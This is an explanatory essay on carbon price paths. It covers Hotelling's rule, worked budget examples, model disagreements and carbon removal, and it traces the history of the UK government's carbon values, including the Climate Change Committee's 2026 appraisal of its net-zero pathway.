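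## From a carbon budget to a price path

A carbon budget limits total emissions but not their timing, because peak warming depends mainly on the total. Economists usually choose the timing that costs least over the whole period. The result is a price path, a carbon price for every year until emissions reach zero.

### Hotelling's rule

Suppose that cutting one more tonne costs $100 this year and will cost $120 next year, and that money invested elsewhere earns 5%. A planner who cuts an extra tonne this year can allow an extra tonne next year and stay within the budget. The swap costs $100 now and saves $120 next year, which is worth about $114 today, so the planner should make it. As the planner shifts more cuts from next year to this year, the last tonne becomes more expensive to cut this year and cheaper next year. The planner stops when next year's cost is 5% above this year's. The same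 reasoning applies to any two years, so on the cheapest path the marginal abatement cost rises at the discount rate, here 5%.

Let C(a) be the cost of cutting emissions in a year by an amount a, in billions of tonnes, and let r be the discount rate. The planner minimises the sum of C(a)·e^(−rt) over all years t, subject to total emissions equalling the budget. At the minimum, the marginal cost in year t is C′(a) = λ·e^(rt), where λ is the shadow price of the budget in today's money and is the same in every year.

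Economists call this Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling, who in 1931 studied the owners of exhaustible resources such as oil. If the value of oil in the ground rose more slowly than the interest rate, owners would pump it now and invest the money, and if it rose faster, they would leave it there. *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle* (Gollier 2024) treats the remaining carbon budget the same way. If firms can save emission permits and expect the permit price to rise faster than the interest rate, they will hoard permits, which pushes up today's price. A stricter budget or the prospect of cheaper technology changes the starting price, but not the rate at which it rises.

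The rule applies only where there is a fixed limit. *Carbon pricing under uncertainty* calls the rule "not welfare based but cap based". The social cost of carbon also rises as the world gets richer and hotter, but EPA's central estimates grow by only about 1.6% a year between 2020 and 2050. A price rising at 5% a year would more than quadruple over the same period.

Seshadri (2018), in *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions*, derived the rule for a fixed budget and then added climate damage to the costs that the planner minimises. The tax then starts higher and grows more slowly, because a tonne cut this year prevents more years of damage than a tonne cut in 2050. Seshadri also found that the tax grows more slowly if abatement gets cheaper with experience. In the most common version of that assumption, experience scales down the whole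 cost curve, and the cheapest plan starts with a lower tax and smaller cuts.

### A worked example

Suppose the world would emit 40 billion tonnes of CO2 every year without a climate policy. The marginal abatement cost rises from zero by $10 a tonne for each billion tonnes cut that year, so the last tonne costs $100 in a cut of 10 billion tonnes and $400 in a cut of all 40 billion. The example assumes that CO2 cannot be removed from the air, so once the price reaches $400, it stays there and emissions stay at zero. The discount rate compounds continuously.

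Cuts are always a tenth of the price, so they grow at the discount rate as well. Anything that grows at a steady rate r adds up to its final value minus its first value, divided by r. If the starting price is P and emissions reach zero after T years, then

Total emissions = 40 × T − (40 − P/10) ÷ r

For a budget of 500 billion tonnes and a 5% discount rate, the starting price is about $101.50, and it climbs to $400 in 27.4 years. Without any policy, the world would have emitted 1,097 billion tonnes in that time. The cuts add up to (40 − 10.15) ÷ 0.05, or 597 billion tonnes, which leaves 500 billion.

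The starting price should also equal the shadow price of the budget. The total discounted cost of this plan is about $71 trillion, including the cost of keeping emissions at zero forever afterwards. Raising the budget from 500 to 501 billion tonnes lowers this cost by $101.4 billion, or $101.40 per extra tonne. The saving per tonne approaches the starting price as the change in the budget gets smaller.

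| Budget (billion tonnes) | Discount rate | Starting price | Price after 20 years | Years until emissions reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | $47 | $129 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 3% | $86 | $157 | 51 |
| 500 | 5% | $102 | $276 | 27 |
| 500 | 3% | $146 | $265 | 34 |

Halving the budget more than doubles the starting price at a 5% discount rate and raises it by about 70% at 3%. A lower discount rate also raises the starting price, because future savings count for more and the planner makes more of the cuts early. Under the 500-billion budget, the 3% path starts $44 higher than the 5% path but is lower by year 20, and emissions end seven years later. Total emissions are the same on both paths, whereas with a damage-based price the discount rate affects how much the world should emit in total.

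Staying within the 130 billion tonnes that now remain for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would require a starting price of $213 at a 5% discount rate, and emissions would have to end within 13 years.

Doing nothing for the first ten years of the 500-billion-tonne plan raises its total discounted cost by 13%. In those ten years the world uses up 400 billion tonnes of the budget. The price then has to jump to $232, compared with $167 in that year on the cheapest path, and emissions have to reach zero 11 years later.

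### How the large models produce a price

Two kinds of integrated assessment model produce carbon prices. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 degrees contrasts the simple models that economists use to estimate the social cost of carbon, such as DICE, with larger models such as REMIND and MESSAGE. The larger models represent power stations, vehicles, factories and farmland in detail, and most leave out climate damage. Researchers use them to find the cheapest way to meet a target.

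In some of these models, the researcher enters a carbon budget and the software searches for the cheapest set of technologies over the whole century. The solution also gives the shadow price, which corresponds to λ in the derivation above. Other models simulate the world one period at a time. The researcher can try a price path, add up the resulting emissions, and adjust the path until the total fits the budget. The Niskanen Center's *Unpacking the IPCC's estimated carbon prices* describes the general method as working backwards from emissions to the price that would produce them.

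The resulting "carbon price" usually represents climate policy as a whole, including the subsidies, bans and efficiency standards that governments also use. In the worked example, if rules for power stations and cars brought about every cut that costs up to $102 a tonne, the world would be on the cheapest path in its first year without any carbon tax, but the shadow price would still be $102. The Niskanen Center complains that people have used high model prices to argue that carbon pricing can't meet climate goals, since most proposals for a US carbon tax start at $25 to $50. A lower tax can work if other policies bring about some of the cuts. Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2022 report, cite a study in which a moderate carbon price, a ban on new coal plants and strong support for clean technology kept the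 extra cost small until 2030. This required all three policies and a higher carbon price afterwards.

Modellers also tend to assume a single global carbon price, under which emissions are cut wherever that is cheapest. Carbon-intensive countries, many of them poor, bear the highest costs under such a price. According to Riahi and colleagues, a fair worldwide permit market would require transfers between countries of several hundred billion dollars a year. Without trading, prices could differ between regions by a factor of up to 100.

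Riahi and colleagues report these median marginal abatement costs, in 2015 dollars per tonne of CO2, with ranges in brackets. I calculated the growth rates from the medians.

| Goal | 2030 | 2050 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C, with more than a two-thirds chance | $90 (60–120) | $210 (140–340) | 4.3% |
| 1.5 °C, with more than an even chance and little or no overshoot | $220 (170–290) | $630 (430–990) | 5.4% |

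These are the costs of cutting the last tonne, and most cuts cost far less. Riahi and colleagues estimate that meeting the 2-degree goal would lower world output in 2050 by 1.3% to 2.7%, and the 1.5-degree goal by 2.6% to 4.2%, before counting any benefit from a cooler climate.

The 2022 figures are too low for anyone starting today, at least for 1.5 degrees. They come from scenarios in which the whole world begins to cut emissions immediately, but emissions have instead risen to a record. The remaining budget for 1.5 degrees has shrunk by about three quarters since the start of 2020, so more recent work on that goal deals largely with overshoot.

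### Why models given the same target disagree

In *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021), the UK government compared two sources of carbon prices for the 1.5-degree goal. One was the median of the IPCC's scenarios, and the other was GloCaF, the government's own model of a frictionless world carbon market with 25 regions and 24 sectors. Officials gave GloCaF the median emissions from the same IPCC scenarios, so both sources had almost the same target. GloCaF's price for 2030 was £147, close to the IPCC median of £163, but its price for 2040 was £576, against £326. Both GloCaF prices were within the middle half of the IPCC range. The officials concluded that no price path is uniquely right for a given temperature target.

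Part of the disagreement concerns what firms know about future prices. In some models, every firm can see prices for the rest of the century. A firm that expects to pay $400 a tonne in 2050 won't build a coal plant now, even if today's price is only $50. In others, firms respond mainly to current prices, so stopping the same plant takes a higher price today.

Economic growth usually raises the carbon price needed to stay within a given budget, because a richer world tends to emit more without a policy and so has to cut more. If baseline emissions in the worked example were 50 billion tonnes a year instead of 40 billion, the starting price for the 500-billion budget would rise from $102 to $151. Lower energy demand has the opposite effect. Riahi and colleagues cite research on the recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic, which found that the carbon price needed for 1.5 degrees was 19% lower if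 energy demand stayed low than if the world returned to its earlier patterns of energy use.

In the scenarios the IPCC collected for its 2018 report, no model could find a path to 1.5 degrees if it assumed fragmented climate policy, heavy use of fossil fuels and marked inequality. A model that finds no path produces no price, so the median price leaves out these failures. Published medians for strict goals are therefore probably too low, because they come only from the models and assumptions that made the goal look achievable.

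Modelled carbon prices can be too high or too low. Evans, Knoedler-Thoma and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon values literature review*, a report for the British government, point out that renewable electricity and electric vehicles got cheaper much faster than modellers had projected, which suggests that carbon prices from older models were too high. They also find that many models neglect behaviour that would make real emissions cuts harder than modelled ones, such as households not insulating their homes even when it would save them money. Most models also cover farming and land use in less detail than energy.

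Gollier modelled the European Union meeting a carbon budget of 49 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent over two 15-year periods, 2021–2035 and 2036–2050. Without any policy, the Union would emit about 115 billion tonnes. The table shows how the cheapest path changes with the assumptions. In it, ρ and η are the impatience and income terms in Ramsey's formula for the discount rate.

| Assumption | Price in the first period | Yearly growth of the expected price |
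|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (ρ = 0.5%, η = 3) | $214 | 3.5% |
| Carbon budget twice as large | $54 | 5.8% |
| Cheapest clean technologies half as costly in the second period | $211 | 3.5% |
| Direct air capture half as costly to scale up in the second period | $127 | 3.2% |
| Discounting as William Nordhaus prefers (ρ = 1.5%, η = 1.45) | $215 | 3.5% |
| Discounting as Nicholas Stern prefers (ρ = 0.1%, η = 1) | $266 | 1.6% |

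Direct air capture, in which machines filter CO2 out of the air for storage underground, is the most expensive option in Gollier's model, so it largely determines the cost of the last tonne. Cheaper solar power hardly changes the carbon price, because the Union would use solar power anyway. Gollier's result explains why models with similar costs for wind and solar power can still produce very different carbon prices, since their assumptions differ about technologies that hardly anyone has used yet.

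Carbon removal also caps the price. If machines in the worked example could take any amount of CO2 out of the air at $200 a tonne, the price would never need to go above $200, and the starting price for the 500-billion-tonne budget would be $79 instead of $102.

The range of prices across models is a poor guide to the probability that any particular price is enough to stay within the carbon budget. Several models can share a mistaken assumption about air capture, and a research team that submits more scenarios has more influence on the median.

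### Cheap promises of carbon removal

The rule that the price rises at the discount rate can give absurd results when the budget applies only to the cumulative total in 2100. If engineers can remove CO2 for $200 a tonne 75 years from now, that cost is worth less than $5 a tonne today at a 5% discount rate. In the worked example, the cheapest plan on paper would start with a price of less than $5, let the world emit about 2,600 billion tonnes, and then remove 2,100 billion of them in the last year. Modellers prevent this by limiting how fast removal can grow, but their models still tend towards the same kind of plan. At a 2% discount rate, the removal would be worth about $45 a tonne today, and delay would look much less attractive.

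Published scenarios include large amounts of CO2 removal. In the scenarios in the IPCC's 2022 *Summary for Policymakers* that limit warming to 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot, burning plants for energy and burying the CO2 removes 30 to 780 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2100, and air capture removes up to 310 billion. Both methods operate at a tiny scale today. *Preserving carbon dioxide removal to serve critical needs* (Shindell and Rogelj, 2025) examines 81 least-cost scenarios that overshoot 1.5 degrees. In 78 of them, compensating for the overshoot and for hard-to-eliminate emissions would use up all the removal the world could sustainably provide. Most removal now relies on land, and expanding it takes a lot of land and water.

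Most of this problem disappears if the budget applies at every moment and not just in 2100. The price then has to rise at the discount rate only until net emissions reach zero. After that, no budget is left to save for later, so the price only needs to be high enough to keep net emissions at zero. In the worked example, it stays at $400. If it kept growing at 5%, it would reach about $800 fourteen years later and pay for removal that the limit does not require.

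Runs of the REMIND model with a 2-degree budget illustrate the trade-off between a lower carbon price now and a higher one later. On the cheapest path that never exceeds the budget, the price in 2025 is $36. On a second path, the price rises exponentially all century and the world can exceed the budget as long as it is back within it by 2100. The price in 2025 is then $23, but in 2100 it is 2.4 times as high as on the first path, and the world removes about twice as much CO2. The second path costs 0.66% of discounted consumption, compared with 0.85% for the first, so a planner who cares only about discounted abatement costs should prefer it.

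The best reason to reject overshoot is that its savings depend on removing CO2 later. If removal turns out to be too expensive in the 2080s, the world will already have emitted the CO2. Riahi and colleagues report estimates that avoiding net removal adds between 5% and 14% to total discounted abatement costs under medium assumptions. Those figures leave out the damage that overshoot does. When the modellers counted climate damage, assumed that it was high and used a low discount rate, avoiding net removal did not raise total costs.

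Governments could also set separate targets for emissions and removals. A single price for both is efficient in principle, since it equalises the cost of the last tonne cut and the last tonne removed, but it might not reflect the harm that large-scale removal does to land and water. Merfort, Strefler and colleagues found in *Separating CO₂ emission from removal targets comes with limited cost impacts* (2025) that separate targets add little to the cost. Governments would still have to choose the level of removal, which affects the carbon price. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the researchers, wants removal targets that are low enough to be sustainable but high enough to attract investment.

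### Should the price start higher and rise more slowly?

Gollier mainly objects that carbon prices rise too fast in most published scenarios. He examined 767 model runs from the database for the IPCC's 2014 report that gave a world carbon price for both 2020 and 2050. The price rose by an average of 7% a year after inflation, with a median of 5.7%. Most of these models assume no uncertainty about the future, so Hotelling's rule implies that the price should rise at the interest rate, which is far lower. By the same rule, the world could stay within the same carbon budget at a lower cost by cutting emissions more now and less later. Gollier suspects that modellers fixed emissions for particular dates to allow for the political difficulty of a high price today. He accepts such scenarios if the modellers state clearly that the scenarios do not minimise cost.

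He then asks whether uncertainty could justify the fast rise. When the economy booms, factories emit more, so the world has to make more expensive cuts to stay within a fixed budget. Cutting a tonne early therefore saves more money when people are rich than when they are poor, like a share that does well only in good times. Investors want a higher return on such assets than on safe government bonds, so the expected carbon price should rise faster than the safe interest rate. Uncertainty about technology and the size of the budget slows the rise, but in his model the effect of the economy is stronger.

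With an interest rate of about 1.2%, he finds that the expected carbon price should rise by 3.5% a year. This explains part of the gap, but the efficient rate is still only half the 7% average. The first-period price of $214 would cut the Union's emissions to about half their 1990 level, close to its official target of a 55% cut by 2030.

The rate of growth is better supported than the $214. When Gollier removes all the risk from his model, the first-period price is still $194, so risk accounts for little of the high starting price. That price depends mainly on the strict budget, and doubling the budget lowers it to $54. His evidence about other models is also getting old. Between 2030 and 2050, the 2022 medians rise by 4.3% a year for 2 degrees and 5.4% for 1.5 degrees. The medians don't follow a single scenario, so the comparison is rough, but the 2-degree rate is fairly close to his 3.5%.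 Someone who thinks climate investments should earn as much as ordinary business investments could defend either rate.

| Price in the first period | Expected price in the second period | Yearly growth | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $443 | 16.0% | 1.51% |
| $100 | $415 | 9.5% | 1.35% |
| $150 | $392 | 6.4% | 1.26% |
| $214 | $362 | 3.5% | 1.22% |

These are also Gollier's figures, and the last column gives the cost of the whole transition as a permanent cut in consumption. In his model, a moderately low starting price adds little to that cost. If the Union starts at $150, the price rises nearly as fast as in the scenarios he criticises, but the transition costs only about 3% more than on the best path. If it keeps the price at $40, the level in its permit market in early 2021, for the full 15 years, the transition costs 24% more.

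The model assumes that governments will do whatever the budget requires in the second period. On the $40 path, they would have to raise the price elevenfold, and a company that doubts they will has little reason to build a cleaner steelworks now. A higher price today gives the company a reason to build it even if it doesn't trust promises about 2040.

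## The United Kingdom's change from damage costs to target-consistent values

In July 2009, British officials stopped valuing a tonne of carbon by the damage it does and began valuing it by the cost of meeting emissions targets. They made the change because a law had capped national emissions and they could not be sure that a damage-based value would keep the country within the cap. In March 2026 the government's climate advisers used the target-based values to calculate the benefits of the targets themselves, a use that the officials who designed the method had warned against.

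### A damage price with a goal inside it

Guidance from 2002 told departments to value emissions at their social cost. In December 2007 the environment ministry, Defra, updated it with evidence from the Stern Review, the economist Nicholas Stern's report to the government on climate change. Defra's new figure, the Shadow Price of Carbon, was £25.50 per tonne of CO2 equivalent (a unit that counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect) for emissions in 2007, and it rose by 2% a year after inflation.

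In Stern's model, a tonne of emissions does more harm when there is already more greenhouse gas in the air, so Defra had to assume a future concentration. It chose 550 parts per million, the top of the range it thought global action might achieve. DECC, the energy and climate department that later took over the work, describes this choice as cautious because a higher concentration gives a higher price.

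When officials assumed a more ambitious climate goal, their damage-based carbon value fell, which weakened the case for any policy that would help to reach the goal. A target-consistent value rises as the goal gets stricter. The two values are equal only at the goal where damage equals abatement cost, and nobody had shown that 550 parts per million was that goal. DECC asked whether Defra's price, even if every country used it, would bring the world to the concentration that Defra had assumed.

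Defra had promised to review its method once officials had better data on abatement costs. The Climate Change Act 2008 then committed the country to cutting emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050, with interim five-year caps. Ministers set the first three caps, for 2008 to 2022, in June 2009. DECC published its new method the following month.

### The reasons for the change

Defra had reported in 2005 that damage estimates ran from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon, or about £270 per tonne of CO2. The Stern figure was an average over many runs of one model, in which the exponent that sets how damage rises with warming varied between 1 and 3. DECC pointed out that an average can hide the worst outcomes and that the model left out effects such as mass migration from flooded countries. It also worried that warming above 2 degrees might set off catastrophic changes. An estimate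 of the harm from one more tonne is of little use if damage stays modest up to some unknown point and then rises sharply.

A better argument came from the emissions targets. Suppose a new road will add a million tonnes of emissions. If the law fixes the national total, somebody else has to cut an extra million tonnes, and the road's emissions cost the country as much as those cuts. At £60 a tonne that is £60 million, even if a tonne does only £20 of damage. So the abatement cost would be the right value even if economists knew the damage exactly. This reasoning assumes that the country will meet its target. If it won't, nobody makes the extra cuts, and the cost of the road's emissions is the damage they do.

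DECC also feared that if each country priced carbon with its own damage estimate, some would free-ride by choosing low figures and leaving emissions cuts to others. The fear was reasonable, since the US government later counted only damage within its own borders and estimated $1 to $7 a tonne. But a country that wants to free-ride can also adopt a weak target, which gives a low target-consistent value. Target-consistent values therefore discourage free-riding only among countries that have already agreed how to share the effort.

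### Why a cap changes what a saved tonne is worth

In 2009 the European Union's Emissions Trading System capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry across its member states, including Britain. Firms could trade allowances within the cap. If a British policy reduced electricity use, power stations would burn less fuel and sell their spare allowances. A plant elsewhere in Europe would use them, and total emissions would stay the same. Britain would gain only the price of the allowances, so DECC valued a tonne saved in this "traded" sector at the allowance price it expected.

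Petrol cars, home gas boilers and most farm emissions were outside the EU Emissions Trading System. Britain had a separate EU target for them, a 16% cut between 2005 and 2020, and DECC valued a tonne saved there at the marginal cost of meeting that target. It therefore valued a tonne saved in 2020 at £25 if it came from insulating homes with electric heating and £60 if it came from insulating homes with gas boilers.

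| Year of emission | Defra's Shadow Price of Carbon | 2009 value, traded sector | 2009 value, non-traded sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £33 | £25 (£14–£31) | £60 (£30–£90) |
| 2030 | £40 | £70 (£35–£105) | £70 (£35–£105) |
| 2050 | £60 | £200 (£100–£300) | £200 (£100–£300) |

The values in the Defra column come from applying Defra's 2% growth rate to £25.50. They are in 2007 prices, while the other columns are in 2009 prices. The new method lowered the value of avoiding a tonne of emissions from power stations in 2020.

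Economists usually prefer a single price, and DECC considered using one. The average of the two 2020 values, £25 and £60 a tonne, would have been £42.50. At that price, officials would approve a £40 measure in the power sector when the country could buy an allowance for £25, wasting £15 a tonne. They would also reject a £50 measure for gas-heated homes and then have to find one that cost £60. DECC accepted that the gap between the values suggested the EU had divided the effort badly between the two sectors, but it wanted negotiators to correct the division rather than have analysts ignore it.

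The two values merged in 2030 because DECC assumed that a worldwide carbon market would be working by then. That assumption now looks far too optimistic, since carbon pricing still covers less than a third of global emissions.

### Six routes to £60

To value non-traded emissions, officials estimated how far emissions in 2020 would exceed the target and the cost of the last measure needed to close the gap. They repeated this with different assumptions about which cuts were feasible. Most estimates of feasible cuts came from the independent advisory body set up under the Act, now called the Climate Change Committee.

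| Cuts assumed to be available by 2020 | Value per tonne |
|---|---|
| Everything the Committee thought feasible | £49 |
| The same, without changes in travel habits that nobody had costed | £63 |
| The same as the first row, but with few cuts in methane and other gases besides CO2 | £63 |
| The government's cautious view of transport, with new cars emitting 115 grams of CO2 per km | £92 |
| The government's view of transport, with new cars emitting 95 grams per km | £63 |
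| The same, with measures to stop people driving more when fuel costs fall | £33 |

The target is the same in every row, yet the highest value is nearly three times the lowest. Most of the spread comes from assumptions about cars. Leaving out about 4 million tonnes of low-cost changes in travel habits was enough to raise the value by £14, because the price depends on the last measure needed, not the average one. DECC rounded the results to £60, with a range of £30 to £90. That range is much narrower than the range of damage estimates but still wide enough to reverse many decisions about home insulation or new roads.

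### The peer reviews

Seven reviewers commented on a draft, and none opposed the move to abatement costs. The economist Frank Ackerman thought damage estimates were so incomplete that they "should play little or no role in policy appraisal", according to DECC's *Response of Government Economists to Peer Reviewers Comments*. Paul Ekins wrote that the old method had encouraged too much optimism about cutting emissions and had also encouraged activities that made the cuts harder.

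Paul Watkiss noticed that the draft value of a traded tonne rose from £26 in 2020 to £70 in 2030, or about 10% a year. On a least-cost path the price rises at the discount rate, so growth that fast suggests that the EU's cap for 2020 was too loose for the long-term goal. Andrew Sentance objected to having two prices and wanted the carbon value to reach £100 by 2025, as a clear signal to business. DECC replied that if the early limits were too weak, the government should tighten them and leave the appraisal values alone. This reply is consistent, but it means that a target-consistent value cannot correct for a weak target, because a lax target produces a low value, which makes high-carbon projects look acceptable.

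In *Peer Review Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, the Oxford economist Dieter Helm accepted the method as the right way to answer one question, "what is the mix of policies which meets the target at least cost?" He thought the government also needed the social cost of carbon (SCC) to judge whether a target was worth meeting. If the SCC turned out to be much lower than the abatement cost, the target was probably badly set, and the wider the gap, the less investors would believe that ministers would stick to the target.

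Helm also doubted the estimates of future abatement costs. Past estimates had often been badly wrong, and he found it remarkable that the draft did not compare them with actual costs. He argued that the government gets its cost information partly from companies with an interest in the answer, and that it rarely picks the cheapest options anyway. His example of a forecasting error was wind power, which the fall in the pound had made more expensive. Later forecasts were mostly too high instead, which also supports his warning about false certainty. According to the Climate Change Committee's *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026), the guaranteed price that offshore wind developers bid for fell by 65% between the first and third government auctions, before costs rose again, and electric car batteries became 77% cheaper between 2015 and 2025.

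He had another objection that better forecasts could not resolve. Britain's targets cover emissions produced in Britain. If a British steelworks closes and builders import steel from a dirtier plant abroad, the country moves closer to its targets while global emissions rise. A value derived from those targets therefore gives officials no reason to prevent the switch to imports.

The reviewers disagreed about whether damage estimates should help to set targets. Ackerman wanted governments to set targets as a precaution against the worst outcomes, without using the SCC. DECC answered that judging whether a target was appropriate required some assessment of damage, and that the precautionary principle provided no method for making that judgement. But it agreed to rely less on a single SCC figure when assessing targets, and to draw on evidence about particular impacts and the risk of catastrophe.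 It also commissioned an update of the model behind the Stern figures.

### The 2021 revision

By 2020 the UK had signed the Paris Agreement and replaced its 80% target with net zero by 2050, which requires removals to balance any remaining emissions. It had also left the EU, and in January 2021 it started its own trading scheme. In September 2021 the government replaced the two sets of values with one.

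The government started from £326 in 2020 prices, the median carbon price for 2040 in the IPCC's scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. It then assumed that the value rises by 1.5% a year both before and after 2040. This gives £241 for 2020, £280 for 2030 and £378 for 2050, each with a range of 50% either way. After adjusting for inflation, the central value for a non-traded tonne emitted in 2020 had more than tripled, and the value for a traded tonne was roughly eight times its previous level.

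The near-term values depend heavily on the growth rate. The IPCC median for 2030 was only £163, so the scenarios that supplied the 2040 figure would have given a much lower value for the near future. If officials had used the government's discount rate of 3.5% a year, as Hotelling's rule implies, the 2030 value would have been about £231. The government justified its slower growth by arguing that Britain's targets require more of the emissions cuts to come early than the global scenarios do, and that many policies need heavy spending years before they cut emissions. Those are good reasons for a higher near-term value, but they don't explain why the rate should be 1.5% rather than 1% or 2.5%. The government called the figure "indicative" and acknowledged that economists had no agreed answer.

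The single series also abandoned the 2009 reasoning about caps. The government now wants departments to value savings in the traded sector in full, because it expects to need extra measures there to reach net zero. Under a fixed British cap, though, a power station that saves a tonne can still sell its allowance to another British firm, which can then emit that tonne. The full value therefore makes sense only if ministers lower the cap in response to such savings. They can do so now that Britain sets its own cap, but the valuation method does not require them to. The energy department, DESNZ, also publishes a range of possible allowance prices in *Traded carbon values used for modelling purposes, 2025* (2026). It presents them as scenarios, not forecasts, and uses them to estimate the cost of buying allowances.

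### The effect on a real decision

Departments apply the carbon values when they assess policies under HM Treasury's appraisal manual, *The Green Book* (2013). The Regulatory Policy Committee checks the quality of the government's impact assessments. Its *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives the central value for 2025 as £273 in 2022 prices, which is the 2021 series value adjusted for inflation.

One of its examples is a 2025 change to the Clean Heat Market Mechanism, a scheme that pushes boiler manufacturers to sell more heat pumps. The impact assessment counted £153 million of carbon savings, or between £77 million and £230 million using the official range of 50% either way. On the 2009 series, adjusted for inflation, the same savings would be worth perhaps £50 million to £70 million, depending on when they occur. The 2021 revision therefore added roughly £80 million to £100 million to this regulation's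 benefits, without changing the emissions it was expected to save.

A high carbon value does not always determine policy. To reduce fuel poverty, the government accepted £70 million of carbon costs from changes to the Warm Home Discount, which lowers energy bills for poorer households.

The government promised in 2021 to review the values every five years, so the next review was due in 2026. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. DECC had made a similar promise in 2009, to review the main values in 2011 and every five years after that, but the UK government later recorded only annual updates and some 2011 guidance on the years after 2050. When the review comes, officials will have to decide what a value consistent with 1.5 degrees means now that warming is about to pass that level.

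### Using the target to justify the target

DECC had kept evidence on climate damages for setting targets, because using target-consistent values to set them would be circular. In March 2026 the Climate Change Committee used target-consistent values to count the benefits of the Balanced Pathway, its recommended route to net zero. The government was then about to propose the seventh carbon budget, for 2038 to 2042, which Parliament had to approve or reject by 30 June.

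The Committee compared the pathway with a scenario in which the UK does nothing more to cut emissions. It valued the avoided emissions at the government's carbon values, which rise from £281 a tonne in 2025 to £409 in 2050, in 2023 prices. It found that discounted benefits over 2025 to 2050 were 3.3 times discounted costs, or between 2.1 and 4.4 times across the official range of carbon values. The net gain was £1,580 billion.

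The earlier worked example, in which damage is £60 a tonne and the abatement cost rises by £2 with each million tonnes cut, shows why such a ratio gives little information about a target.

| Cut required (million tonnes) | Target-consistent value | Total cost | Benefit-cost ratio at that value | Benefit-cost ratio at £60 of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £40 | £0.4 billion | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | £100 | £2.5 billion | 2.0 | 1.2 |
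| 70 | £140 | £4.9 billion | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | £200 | £10 billion | 2.0 | 0.6 |

With target-consistent values, every target appears to offer the same value for money, and the apparent net gain rises as the target gets stricter. When emissions cuts are valued by the damage they avoid, the cuts of 70 million and 100 million tonnes cost more than they are worth.

The Committee's calculation is less circular than this, because its carbon values come from global scenarios rather than the cost of its own pathway. But it had also used those values to choose the measures in the pathway, generally leaving out any that cost more per tonne. If a measure is chosen because it costs less than £300 a tonne, and each tonne it saves is then valued at £300, it is bound to show a net benefit. The Committee also described avoided climate damage as the pathway's largest benefit, although it acknowledged that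 the values were not based on damage.

In its defence, the Committee pointed out that the Green Book endorses these values and that damage estimates vary too much to replace them. It cited a survey in which the SCC for 2050 ranged from £72 to £945, which includes the official £409. It also argued that the values reflect damage indirectly, because climate science justifies the targets behind them. The IPCC has found that the global benefits of keeping warming below 2 degrees outweigh the costs. That finding helps to justify a 2-degree limit, but the British values come from scenarios for 1.5 degrees, which cost more to achieve. It therefore does not show that the last and most expensive cuts are worthwhile.

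The Committee's better answer was to repeat the calculation with damage-based values, which avoids the circularity. It found two G7 governments, Canada's and Germany's, that recommend such values for appraisal, and it used Canada's because they were lower. They run from £166 to £390 a tonne in 2050, against £355 to £881 for Germany's. With Canada's values, the pathway's benefits were 1.9 to 3.2 times its costs, and its net gain was between £630 billion and £1,560 billion.

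Raising or lowering the Committee's carbon values by 50% changes the pathway's net gain by £790 billion, so the carbon savings must be worth about £1,580 billion, the same as the whole net gain. Without counting them, the pathway roughly breaks even, because fuel savings and better health about cover the costs. The ratio of 3.3 therefore depends entirely on the carbon value, but even a small carbon value would make the pathway worth following. If offshore wind construction costs stay high, which is the Committee's least favourable assumption about the technology, the pathway would lose about £130 billion without carbon savings. It would then break even at a carbon value of roughly £25 a tonne in 2025, rising to about £35 in 2050. The average published damage estimate, about $56, is above these values, while the most common estimates, $7 to $14, are below them.

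Such a break-even value would have avoided the circularity. Readers could have compared it with whatever damage estimate they found credible, and nobody would have had to defend £281 as a measure of harm.

*No, we don't think we do believe this climate change plan*, from the free-market Adam Smith Institute, criticises the Committee's use of target-consistent values, complaining that "no consideration is given as to whether Net Zero by 2050" is the right goal. This is a fair objection to the headline ratio, but it overlooks the test with Canada's values. The institute also mocks the Committee for counting more walking and less meat as benefits. This objection matters because, without carbon savings, the pathway breaks even only if such gains to health and comfort are counted. On equipment and running costs alone, it costs about £4 billion a year more than it saves, or 0.2% of GDP.

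The choice of discount rate made less difference. The Committee used 3.5% for most costs and benefits, and using 2.5% instead raised the ratio only from 3.3 to 3.4. HM Treasury changed its approach to discounting in October 2026, so the published figures no longer follow its current manual.

Even the Canadian test is a partial check on the target, because the Committee compared its pathway only with doing nothing more. A pathway's total benefits can far exceed its costs even if some of its cuts are not worth making. In 2050, a measure that costs £400 a tonne is worth taking at the British value of £409 but not at any value in Canada's range. Deciding whether 2050 is the right date for net zero would mean comparing it with, say, 2045 and 2060, and valuing the difference in emissions by the damage it would cause.

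## The Stern–Stiglitz price corridor

Britain's carbon values apply to one country's policies. In 2017 an international group of experts estimated the range of carbon prices, or corridor, that the world would need to stay within the Paris limits. Analysts still use this corridor to judge real carbon taxes and permit markets.

The High-Level Commission on Carbon Prices (2017) grew out of the 2016 UN climate conference in Marrakesh. The Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition, a World Bank initiative, chose the economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz to lead it. The eleven other members were economists and specialists in climate and energy from countries such as Brazil, China, India and Mali. The Commission was asked to find prices that would deliver the Paris temperature goal while supporting economic development. It was not asked whether the goal was worth its cost, so it used cost-effectiveness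 analysis and did not estimate the damage that meeting the goal would avoid. However, an appendix concludes that most published damage estimates are probably far too low.

### Three kinds of evidence

The Commission looked first at technology roadmaps, which set out what each industry has to do and by when. Analysts can use these to work out a switching price, the carbon price at which a clean option costs the same as the dirty one it replaces. If a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour and wind power costs $18 more per megawatt-hour, the switching price is $20 a tonne.

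Switching prices vary widely between countries. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2016 that new wind farms could compete with new coal plants in the United States without a carbon price, but needed $20 a tonne in China and $60 in Germany, where the wind is less favourable. Replacing existing coal plants would take higher prices of $10, $30 and $80 respectively, because their owners had already paid to build them.

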